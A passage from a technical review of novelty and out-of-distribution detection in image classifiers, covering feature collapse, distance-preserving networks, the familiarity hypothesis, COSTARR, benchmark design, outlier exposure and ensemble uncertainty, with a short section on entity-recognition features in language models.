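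exp(−Σ λ̂ᵢ log λ̂ᵢ)

which equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. In six of the eight collections, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, so a network trained on ten classes would use only about ten of its 2,048 directions. The exceptions were rocks and rubbish, whose images vary greatly within each class. There the effective rank was about 62 and 13 times the number of classes.

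The extreme case is *neural collapse*, in which all training inputs of a class have the same features and C classes occupy only C − 1 dimensions. The networks had not reached this state. In 38 of 40 tests, novel inputs still had, on average, larger components outside the main directions than known inputs did. *CORE* (2026) uses a similar component, the part of the feature vector that does not affect the logits. Combining it with confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.849 across five tests and the best result in three of them.

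Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss during training. They took the features of DINOv2, a large network trained on varied unlabelled images, removed the directions that separate the known classes, and trained each network to learn features from what remained. For three distance-based detectors, this lowered average FPR@95 on images from other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points, but detection of unseen classes within the same domain improved only slightly or not at all. DINOv2's own features showed the same imbalance, with an FPR@95 of 1% on other domains and 81% on unseen classes within the domain. Features that distinguish photographs from tissue slides may not help to recognise a new type of tissue.

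### Feature collapse and distance-preserving networks

Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced the term *feature collapse* for this kind of overlap. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), learns a centre for each class and scores an input by its distance from the nearest centre. To keep the network sensitive to its input, they add a penalty during training:

penalty = β (‖∇K(x)‖² − 1)²

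Here K(x) is the sum of the input's similarities to the class centres, ∇K(x) measures how fast that sum changes as the input changes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows if the sum changes too quickly or too slowly. Limiting only fast changes would not prevent collapse, because the sum stays constant when a network gives every input the same features.

The paper describes its explanation of why this works as speculative. At any input, ∇K(x) points in a single direction, and the penalty does not preserve sensitivity in perpendicular directions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so the network could still ignore changes in nearly every direction.

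Later methods changed the network's structure instead. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which uses *spectral normalisation* to limit how much each layer can stretch distances. Its network also has *residual connections*, which add a layer's input x to its output g(x). If g changes by at most c per unit of distance, with c below 1, then

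(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

so the combined layer cannot merge two different inputs. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. If c is 0.5, ten such layers might preserve only 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the original distance. Image networks also usually reduce the number of dimensions along the way. No continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 can give every possible input different features, so these networks preserve distances only approximately.

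*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as novel, one method's AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 with the constraint, and another's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. But the constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may account for only part of the improvement. Classification accuracy was a poor indicator of the failure, at 93.6% without the constraint and 95.7% with it. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) also gives a toy example in which networks with and without collapsed features had equal test accuracy.

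*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU) simplified the approach by training an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fitting one Gaussian per class to its features. The paper compares several methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
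| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |

DUQ did worse than an ordinary classifier's entropy on all three tests. DDU did best, but it differs from the ordinary classifier in both its scoring rule and its features. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, DDU's AUROC was only 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider network.

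Training can also be difficult. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to produce a reasonable classifier on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and attributes this to the penalty. Careful tuning later made training possible. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* presents a network with both distance limits built in. It improved on DUQ, but the tests used small greyscale images of clothing, digits and letters.

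*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that distance-preserving constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved detection on simple tasks but not significantly on more complex ones. Training the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it did not prevent collapse, and some features that were unhelpful for classification still disappeared completely.

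*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that limiting how much a network stretches distances can itself increase collapse, citing a theorem that such limits concentrate the features around their average. The theorem does not establish that collapse increases, because features can concentrate through a change of scale alone. For example, dividing every feature by ten brings all inputs closer together but loses no information and leaves Mahalanobis distances unchanged.

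Distance-preserving constraints also apply equally to useful and useless differences. A network that has to retain the medical test result would also have to retain the planet's temperature, and van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that this can make accurate classification harder.

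## Experiments on what the scores respond to

In *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) reported that a classifier's logits detect unseen classes fairly well, despite arguing that they should do poorly if training discards whatever does not help to tell the known classes apart. With a ResNet-34 trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, the maximum logit detected the other four with an AUROC of 0.776. A non-linear oracle trained on the same features reached 0.905. When the network was trained on all ten classes, the oracle reached 0.987.

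The scoring rule therefore accounted for a loss of 0.129 and the missing features for a loss of 0.082. On CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 novel classes, the corresponding losses were 0.072 and 0.020. The maximum logit leaves much of the information in the features unused.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the *familiarity hypothesis*, which is that the maximum logit detects novelty mainly because familiar features are missing, not because new ones are present. A learned feature is *familiar* if images of the known classes normally activate it.

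This happens because a logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose a network has four features, and its "dog" logit gives a weight of 2 to a muzzle, 1 to fur, 1.5 to floppy ears and −2 to wheels. A typical dog activates the first three at 3, 3 and 2, so its logit is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. An otter, which belongs to no known class, activates the muzzle feature at 1 and the fur feature at 3, so its logit is 5. If no other class gives it a higher logit, the otter looks novel. Its webbed feet don't affect the result, because the network has no feature for them.

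New content can also lower a logit directly, by activating a feature with a negative weight. For a toy dog on wheels, each unit of wheel activation would lower the dog logit by two points. According to the hypothesis, this second mechanism matters little in practice.

Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of known classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, and images of the other four classes had about six. Novel images also had fewer active features at every other threshold except the lowest.

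Earlier studies had found that novel images have shorter feature vectors, which Dietterich and Guyer cite as further evidence, but this pattern is not general. Müller and Hein attribute it mostly to simple networks and very long training, and Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, find that novel inputs do not have consistently longer or shorter vectors. These findings don't rule out the hypothesis, because length counts every feature equally, while a logit gives some features more weight than others. An image of an otter could have a long feature vector and still lack most of the features that contribute to the "dog" logit.

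### Blurring the object

A count of active features does not show whether the missing ones describe the object or its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined each object. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, with extra training images from ImageNet, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. The experiment then had three steps:

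1. Take a photograph of a known object and replace the pixels inside its outline with a heavily blurred version, leaving the background alone.
2. Measure how each feature's activation changes, and average the change over all images of the class. A feature that falls by more than 0.02 is a *presence* feature, since it responds to something in the object. One that rises by more than 0.02 is an *absence* feature.
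3. Split each group again by whether the feature has a positive or negative weight in the logit for that class.

This gives four types of feature. For any novel image, one can calculate how much each type lowers the logit compared with an average image of the class. The last column of the table lists these amounts for the novel image with the lowest maximum logit.

| Feature type | Activation after blurring | Weight | Reduction in logit |
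|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.050 |

The first two types account for 98% of the logit reduction in this novel image, and blurring a known object lowers its logit through the same two types. The classifier responded to the novel object much as it would to a known object with its details removed. Negative presence features, which new content could have activated, contributed less than 2%.

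Positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in novelty scores across the 857 novel images. The novel images that scored as most familiar activated these features more strongly than an average known image did. These images were the hardest to detect because they contained familiar features.

The 0.02 cut-off may be a weakness because it excludes any feature that hardly responds to dogs, even if a novel object activates that feature strongly and so lowers the "dog" logit. Dietterich and Guyer report that removing the cut-off does not change their conclusions. The hypothesis is partly true by construction, since no logit can respond to a property for which the network has no feature. Beyond that, the experiment showed that the features the network did have affected the scores mostly through their absence.

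### The same pattern in transformers

These experiments used convolutional networks. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) found a similar pattern in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, although it was not testing the hypothesis. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a feature vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The list had 7,680 entries, of which at most 128 were nonzero for any image. Each class had its own core entries, with very little overlap between classes.

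Novel images activated the core entries of the class that the classifier assigned to them, but more weakly than real members of that class did. For example, photographs of wild species that the classifier labelled as plant pots activated the plant-pot entries but barely activated the rosehip entries. The classifier had therefore assigned novel images to the class whose familiar features they came closest to having.

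Besides being weaker, activity in the novel images was spread more evenly over the core entries, while in known images it was concentrated in a few. Oh and colleagues built a detector that divides out the total activity and compares only its distribution with the class average. It reached an average AUROC of 0.873 on five novel data sets, against 0.810 for maximum probability. A detector can therefore identify novelty from an unusual pattern of familiar features, without using their overall strength.

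Two other studies suggest the same thing. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that novel images have a lower maximum logit than known ones but higher logits for the remaining classes, in a convolutional network and two transformers. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had a vision-language model describe what each sparse feature responds to, then asked it whether the descriptions fitted 200 known and 200 novel images. The descriptions fitted the novel images less often, especially in later layers. So familiar features sometimes respond to novel images that don't contain what those features usually respond to.

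### Maximum logit against Mahalanobis distance

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit would detect novelty better than Mahalanobis distance. A logit weights each feature separately for each class, so it can concentrate on the features that matter for that class. Mahalanobis distance cannot do this because its covariance matrix is shared across classes.

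The first five rows of the table give their results, and the last two give averages over eight novel data sets from Karmacharya and colleagues.

| Network | Known classes | Novel images | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-100 | 6 from CIFAR-10 | Other 4 classes | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| DenseNet-100 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 10 other classes | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ResNet-34 | 6 from ImageNette | Other 4 classes | 0.814 | 0.454 |
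| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 1,000 easy classes | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 1,000 hard classes | 0.732 | 0.515 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Eight data sets | 0.872 | 0.740 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Eight data sets | 0.753 | 0.894 |

The prediction held for every convolutional network but failed for the transformer. The difference also appeared on a hard set of novel ImageNet classes, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.469 with the ResNet-50 and 0.713 with the transformer. The maximum logit scored 0.725 with the ResNet-50 and 0.642 with the transformer.

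This failure does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns what the maximum logit responds to. The maximum logit's ranking against another detector also depends on how well that detector suits the network. For example, Müller and Hein found that normalisation makes Mahalanobis distance work better with many networks. However, Mahalanobis distance's success with the transformer shows that the features contained evidence of novelty that the maximum logit did not reflect.

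The ranking of scores also depends on how close the unseen classes are to the known ones. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch on photographs of birds or insects and tested them on species at seven degrees of taxonomic distance. On the closest relatives of the known species, maximum-logit and maximum-probability scores outperformed nearest-neighbour distance and disagreement among several networks. These relatives were still the hardest to detect, because they share so many features with known species that the classifier often accepts them with high confidence, which Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap".

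### Hidden objects and mixed scenes

The second prediction was that covering part of a known object would make it look novel. In the invented example, a fence hiding a dog's muzzle lowers the dog's logit from 12 to 6, close to the otter's 5.

Dietterich and Guyer tested this with their blurred photographs. The maximum logit separated sharp images of known objects from sharp images of novel ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred the images of known objects and left those of novel objects sharp, AUROC fell to 0.540. A threshold strict enough to reject most novel objects would therefore also reject most of the blurred known ones.

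A smooth blur is not a realistic obstruction, and the blur itself may have affected the features. It also left the object's outline and the whole background in place, and one or both may explain why the blurred images still looked slightly more familiar than the novel ones. The result supports the prediction but does not show how large the effect would be for an animal behind a fence.

The hypothesis also implies the opposite error. If the otter stands next to a fully visible dog, the dog supplies the muzzle, fur and ears, and the maximum logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer did not test this case because they excluded photographs with more than one object. They suggest locating each object and scoring it separately, which works only if the system can locate objects it has never learned to recognise. Other methods look for content that the known classes do not explain.

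An attacker can also create false familiarity. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that small alterations could easily make an image look more familiar to the classifier, and Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues confirmed this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

### Training on auxiliary classes

The third prediction was that training a network on additional labelled classes should give it more informative features, even if nobody needs it to recognise those classes. A network may respond only to kinds of variation that occurred in its training data. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment on kittens raised among either vertical or horizontal stripes. The kittens later chased a rod held in the same direction as their stripes and ignored it when it was held the other way.

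One experiment used ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel. One network trained on the known classes alone, and another trained on those and the remaining 80. For both networks, the novelty score was the maximum of the logits for the ten known classes. Training on the 80 extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

Some features also became more specialised. In the ordinary network, every feature was strongly active for between 20% and 65% of known images. After auxiliary training, 5 of the 384 features were active for no more than 2% of them. Another 20 were active for at least 70%, which Dietterich and Guyer could not explain. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, so the extra training appears to have made the network's measure of familiarity more precise without enabling it to represent the novel classes fully. Mahalanobis distance improved much less,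 from 0.540 to 0.588.

Two other differences could account for some of the gain. The second network was trained on nine times as many images, 45,000 instead of 5,000. The auxiliary classes were also close to the novel ones. CIFAR-100 consists of 20 groups of five related classes, such as five kinds of tree. If the classes are chosen at random, each novel class has a 99.9% chance of being related to at least one of the 80 auxiliary classes. An unseen class in real use may not be related to any class in the training data.

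Lang and colleagues' experiments reduce the first concern because they varied the labels instead of adding images. Networks trained to distinguish species detected novelty better than networks trained on broader groups, even when the novel classes were only distantly related to the known ones. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) also found that more diverse features can help, though only on small synthetic data sets.

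Extra classes can make results worse if the training method uses them differently. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that add images from outside the known classes and train the network to give them small feature vectors. These methods excelled on small tests with four known CIFAR-10 classes. On ImageNet, where the added images could closely resemble known classes, they sometimes did worse than ordinary training.

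The familiarity hypothesis helps to explain this. A network that learns to suppress its response to wolves also suppresses the features that dogs share with wolves, so dogs produce weaker features and look novel too. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this *magnitude collapse*, and found that no scoring rule applied afterwards could restore the lost information. Giving all the added images a single extra label, "other", avoided the problem and worked best overall. Dietterich and Guyer's auxiliary classes each kept their own label, so these results are not a large-scale test of their method. The results do show that success on CIFAR is weak evidence for success on ImageNet when training uses added classes.

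The hypothesis has a similar implication for *ensembles*, groups of networks whose outputs are combined. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from measuring uncertainty more carefully with the same familiar features. They argue that an ensemble would improve detection substantially only if its networks learned different representations.

### Small weights and COSTARR

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that logit-based detectors respond to missing familiar features, and attribute this limitation to the classifier's weights. A feature that is useful for recognising trucks may be irrelevant to dogs, so training gives it a weight near zero in the "dog" logit, which helps to classify known images. But if a novel object has some of a dog's features and also strongly activates the truck feature, the small weight means that the "dog" logit barely reflects the odd combination. They call this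 explanation the *attenuation hypothesis*.

Suppose a class has weights of 2 and 0.01 for two features, and its average image has activations of 3 and 1. That image gets a logit of 6.01. A novel image with activations of 3 and 20 gets a logit of 6.2, so it looks slightly more familiar, although its second feature is 20 times the class average.

Their detector, COSTARR, puts two lists end to end. F contains the features, and H contains each feature multiplied by its weight for the class with the highest logit. The detector compares the combined list C with μ, the average list for correctly classified training images of that class:

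K(x) = λ(x) × (1 + cos(C, μ))/2

Here λ(x) is the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists have the same proportions. A high K means that the input looks known, so K runs in the opposite direction to a novelty score.

In the example, μ is (3, 1, 6, 0.01) and the novel image's list is (3, 20, 6, 0.2). Their cosine similarity is 0.45. If logits range from 0 to 10, the average known image scores 0.60 and the novel image 0.45, so COSTARR reverses the logits' ranking. Rabinowitz and colleagues give a real case from one ImageNet class. Forty known images had an average logit of 8.96, and the novel images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the class had an average of 8.14. The average COSTARR score was 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the novel ones.

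The main test used five ImageNet networks and novel images from four data sets. It measured accuracy at a threshold chosen in advance on separate known and novel images, and counted rejections of novel images as correct. COSTARR had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of network and data set. On NINCO, the set that people had checked for overlap with ImageNet, its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.001 to 0.031, depending on the network.

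The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the detector. Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of the score and measured performance on three of the networks. The table gives their NINCO results as the area under a curve, where a larger area is better. The curve plots the share of known images that are both accepted and correctly classified against the share of novel images accepted.

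| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Similarity of H only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of F only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of F and H | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

With ResNet-50, H alone does much worse than F and H together, as expected if small weights were hiding a lot of information. With the two newer networks, the difference is only 0.002 or 0.003. With Hiera-H, H alone beats the maximum logit by 0.101, even though both use the same weighted features.

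The logit adds the entries of H together, so many different patterns can produce the same total, whereas the similarity score checks whether the pattern fits the class. Much of COSTARR's advantage on the newer networks may therefore come from keeping the pattern, as Oh and colleagues' detector does, and little from undoing the small weights. The comparison is not exact because the versions without the logit also choose the class by similarity, which changes the classifications.

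The phrase "unfamiliar features" does not quite fit COSTARR. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that every feature has a large weight for at least one known class, so the detector responds to unusual combinations of features that the network already learned. F, H and the logits all come from one feature map, so such a detector could respond to an otter image that weakly activates truck features, but not to the otter's webbed feet if the network never learned a feature for them.

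### Known and unknown names in language models

Language models have a comparable mechanism for names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Google's Gemma 2 models. They found some features that respond to people, films, songs and cities the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to those it can't. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat version decline questions about famous people, and strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about obscure ones.

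Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer. Features that lead it to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan suppresses them, but an invented name does not, so the model declines because familiarity is missing. The mechanism can fail when a question contains a familiar name but the model does not know the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name and gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write.

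## Benchmark comparisons of methods, training changes and larger models

A benchmark runs many detectors on the same known and unseen classes and ranks them, usually by AUROC. The ranking is fair only if the detectors use equally good features. The ranking applies to other unseen classes only to the extent that they resemble the ones in the test.

Many early comparisons were unfair to simple methods. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) found that carefully training an ordinary classifier could match most of the progress reported for newer methods. One of their tests used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes. In earlier papers, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.577 on this test, and the best newer method reached 0.793. Vaze and colleagues trained a standard small network for longer, with more varied images and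 softened labels, which raised maximum probability to 0.827 and the maximum logit to 0.830. ARPL+CS, a leading method, also improved with better training, and its average over six benchmarks was within 0.001 of the maximum logit's.

Networks that classify known images more accurately also tend to be better at detecting images from unseen classes. The correlation was 0.95 across five benchmarks, but this figure combines easy and hard data sets, and both tasks are easier on an easy data set. Five ResNets of increasing depth, all trained on ImageNet, provide better evidence, with a correlation of at least 0.99.

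Some changes in training break this pattern. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the energy score's average AUROC on six novel data sets fell from 0.945 to 0.835.

### How the choice of unseen classes shapes the result

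*OpenOOD* includes four tests that split the classes of a single data set, one of them with 50 known and 50 unseen classes from CIFAR-100. A random split doesn't control how similar the two groups are. Another common test takes its known classes from CIFAR-10 and its unseen classes from CIFAR-100. A network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks might then have to reject bees, porcupines and babies, and it could do so by reacting to low-level differences between the images.

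Vaze and colleagues designed the *Semantic Shift Benchmark* to test for new classes more directly. Three of its four parts each cover one kind of object: birds, cars or aircraft. A network that has learned to distinguish 100 bird species has had a reasonable chance to learn how species differ. The bird test sorts the unseen species by difficulty in three steps:

1. Take human labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, in every photograph.
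2. Calculate how often each attribute appears in each species.
3. Compare each unseen species with the known ones on these frequencies, and place those that closely resemble a known species in the harder groups.

The table gives AUROC for the maximum logit and for ARPL+, a simpler version of ARPL+CS, using ResNet-50 networks.

| Known classes | Maximum logit, easy | Maximum logit, hard | ARPL+, easy | ARPL+, hard |
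|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.755 |
| 98 car models | 0.940 | 0.822 | 0.948 | 0.836 |
| 50 aircraft models | 0.907 | 0.823 | 0.870 | 0.777 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.740 |

Moving from easy to hard classes lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.12. Changing the method changed AUROC by less than 0.05, and neither method was better in every comparison. Increasing the number of unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000, chosen at random from ImageNet, lowered AUROC by only about 0.006.

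The ImageNet part measures an unseen class's similarity to the known classes by counting the steps to each of the 1,000 known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories and adding them up. This is a weakness because an unseen class that is very close to one known class but far from the other 999 can count as easy.

Wang and colleagues ran methods from OOD detection and open-set recognition on both fields' tests. Methods that did well on one kind of test usually did well on the other, and the maximum logit and energy were the most consistent scores. But the best method on one kind was not always the best on the other. With an ordinary ResNet-18, a trainable version of ODIN averaged 0.972 on six novel data sets, ahead of the maximum logit's 0.944. On four tests with held-out classes, the maximum logit was ahead, averaging 0.903 to ODIN's 0.862.

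They also tested covariate shift on its own, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The maximum logit separated ordinary photographs from artistic renditions of the same classes with an AUROC of 0.867, but its AUROC for photographs of hard unseen classes was only 0.751 in the same experiments. This is a fault in a novelty detector, because it detected renditions of known classes more reliably than photographs of unknown ones. A developer who wants warnings about any change might still welcome the sensitivity to artistic renditions.

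Activations inside the network are consistent with this. Unseen CIFAR-10 classes produced much the same peak activations as known classes in the early layers and differed only in later ones. Activations for images of house numbers differed from the start, then became more similar to those for known images in the later layers. A new class in familiar surroundings would not show those early differences.

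Lang and colleagues used birds and insects to test how novelty detection varies with the taxonomic distance between unseen classes and known species. With a single network trained from scratch, the maximum logit's AUROC on the closest relatives of known species was 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Performance generally improved with distance but fell at the greatest distance, where the unseen classes were plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants were already familiar to the network because they had often appeared, unlabelled, in the background of the training photographs.

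### Which scores lead under which shift

The best score also depends on the features. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (November 2025, revised February 2026), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared about 20 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the broader class groups of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet.

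They used CLIP's features to sort the novel data sets into near, middle and far groups. House numbers fell in the middle group when CIFAR-10 was the known data set and in the far group when Tiny ImageNet was. OpenOOD puts digits in the far group for CIFAR-10, so the two benchmarks' results for "far" novelty are not directly comparable.

The comparison uses two measures, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and its generalised version (AUGRC). Both are computed by accepting inputs one at a time, from most to least familiar. In a novelty test, each accepted novel input is a failure. AURC averages the share of failures among the accepted inputs over these steps, while AUGRC averages the number of accepted failures divided by the total number of inputs.

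If the order is known, novel, known, novel, the failure shares are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so AURC is 0.33. AUGRC divides the failure counts by all four inputs instead, which gives 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so AUGRC is 0.25. Swapping the first two inputs raises AURC to 0.58 and AUGRC to 0.31, because AURC penalises a mistake at the top of the list far more heavily.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then looked for differences between scores that were unlikely to be due to chance:

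1. Rank the scores separately for each combination of data sets, training method and measure.
2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ.
3. Compare every pair of scores with a Conover test, using Holm's correction to allow for the large number of comparisons.
4. Find the groups in which no two scores differ significantly, and report the leading group.

Scores in the same group may still differ, since the test may simply have had too little data to separate them.

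| Task | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Transformer, pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified known images | Maximum probability, GEN | Maximum probability, GEN |
| Near novelty | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error, ViM |
| Middle novelty | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Far novelty | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error, ViM |

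GEN measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities across classes. NNGuide combines the classifier's confidence with the input's similarity to nearby training images. fDBD uses the distance to the boundary between classes, and CTM uses the angle between an input's features and those typical of a class. GradNorm measures how much a training step towards equal class probabilities would change the network's weights. Kernel PCA error measures how much of an input's features is lost when they are rebuilt from the main directions of the training data.

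Neural collapse may explain some of the pattern. The VGG-13 network trained on Tiny ImageNet came close to it. Each known class formed a tight cluster, so images that fell between clusters stood out by their angle. The fine-tuned transformer kept more of the variation from pretraining, and class averages were less useful for that model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features matter more than how sophisticated the score is.

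Their results show that the ranking depends on the features, but the two networks differ in both architecture and pretraining, so it is unclear which property is responsible. The novelty tests also leave out images from known classes that the classifier got wrong. The classifier often gives those images low confidence, so a detector in real use would face a harder task.

### Outlier exposure

*Outlier exposure* trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. With K known classes, it minimises

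average of −log p_y(x) + α × average of −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)

where x is a known image with label y, x′ is an outlier, and α sets the balance. The second term is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, that minimum is 2.30. If the classifier instead gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the term is 4.15.

The method does very well on small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that it raised the average AUROC of maximum probability on six novel data sets from 0.934 to 0.986, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.798 to 0.787, on the Tiny ImageNet test with held-out classes.

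It also performed poorly at a larger scale. The next table gives the maximum logit's AUROC with ResNet-50 networks. The outliers were either photographs of places or YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million general images. The last column averages the easy and hard tests for ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft. These averages are recalculated here because the ones printed for outlier exposure do not match the individual results.

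| Training | ImageNet, hard | Birds, hard | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.751 | 0.793 | 0.841 |
| Outliers from Places | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.810 |
| Outliers from YFCC15M | 0.726 | 0.703 | 0.742 |

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to the outliers. They measured the average distance from each novel test image to its nearest neighbours among the outliers, and detection worsened as that distance grew. In the small benchmarks, the nearest neighbours of novel test images were typically outliers from training, so the detector had in effect already been trained on examples of what it had to reject.

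Li and colleagues found another drawback. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with added outliers from Tiny ImageNet's parent collection. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the novel data sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look unlike the outliers. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on known classes under covariate shift, including pictures from other collections and pictures with noise, blur or fog. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar images may also lower its confidence on known classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in fog.

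### An extra class for everything else

A developer can instead give all the outliers one extra label. The network can then reject an input directly, but it learns the new class only from the examples the developer chose.

Li and colleagues trained a network on two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

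Two outlier classes are a very small sample of everything outside the known classes, so the experiment shows how an extra class can fail, but not how often a well-chosen one would. Li and colleagues call adding an extra class the most natural way to fix the mismatch between classification and novelty detection, provided that its examples represent what the system will meet. They consider this condition unrealistic for a self-driving car.

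Lang and colleagues changed the features without using any outliers. To stop close relatives from sharing so many features, they trained networks to identify species while making it hard to read broader groups, such as families, from the features. AUROC on the closest relatives of known birds rose from 0.680 to 0.699, but detection of more distant classes got worse. The opposite approach, training the network to encode the broader groups, also raised AUROC on close relatives, to 0.693. With insects, both approaches reached 0.766. Because encouraging shared features helped almost as much as removing them, the gains are hard to attribute to their removal.

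### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

An ensemble offers a new signal, which is how much its members disagree. Uncertainty in the averaged prediction has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

Suppose two networks choose between cats and dogs. If one gives cats 90% and the other gives them 10%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement. If both networks give cats 50%, the total is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. The average entropy of the individual networks measures *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from inherently ambiguous inputs, and the disagreement measures *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which network is right.

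Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty, though it seems closer to novelty, measures something different. With unlimited data on known classes, uncertainty about a model's parameters can disappear, along with the disagreement between plausible parameter settings, even though unseen classes still exist. They illustrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that used fixed ResNet-18 features and a Bayesian approximation for its last layer. As the training data grew, its detection of unseen classes got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

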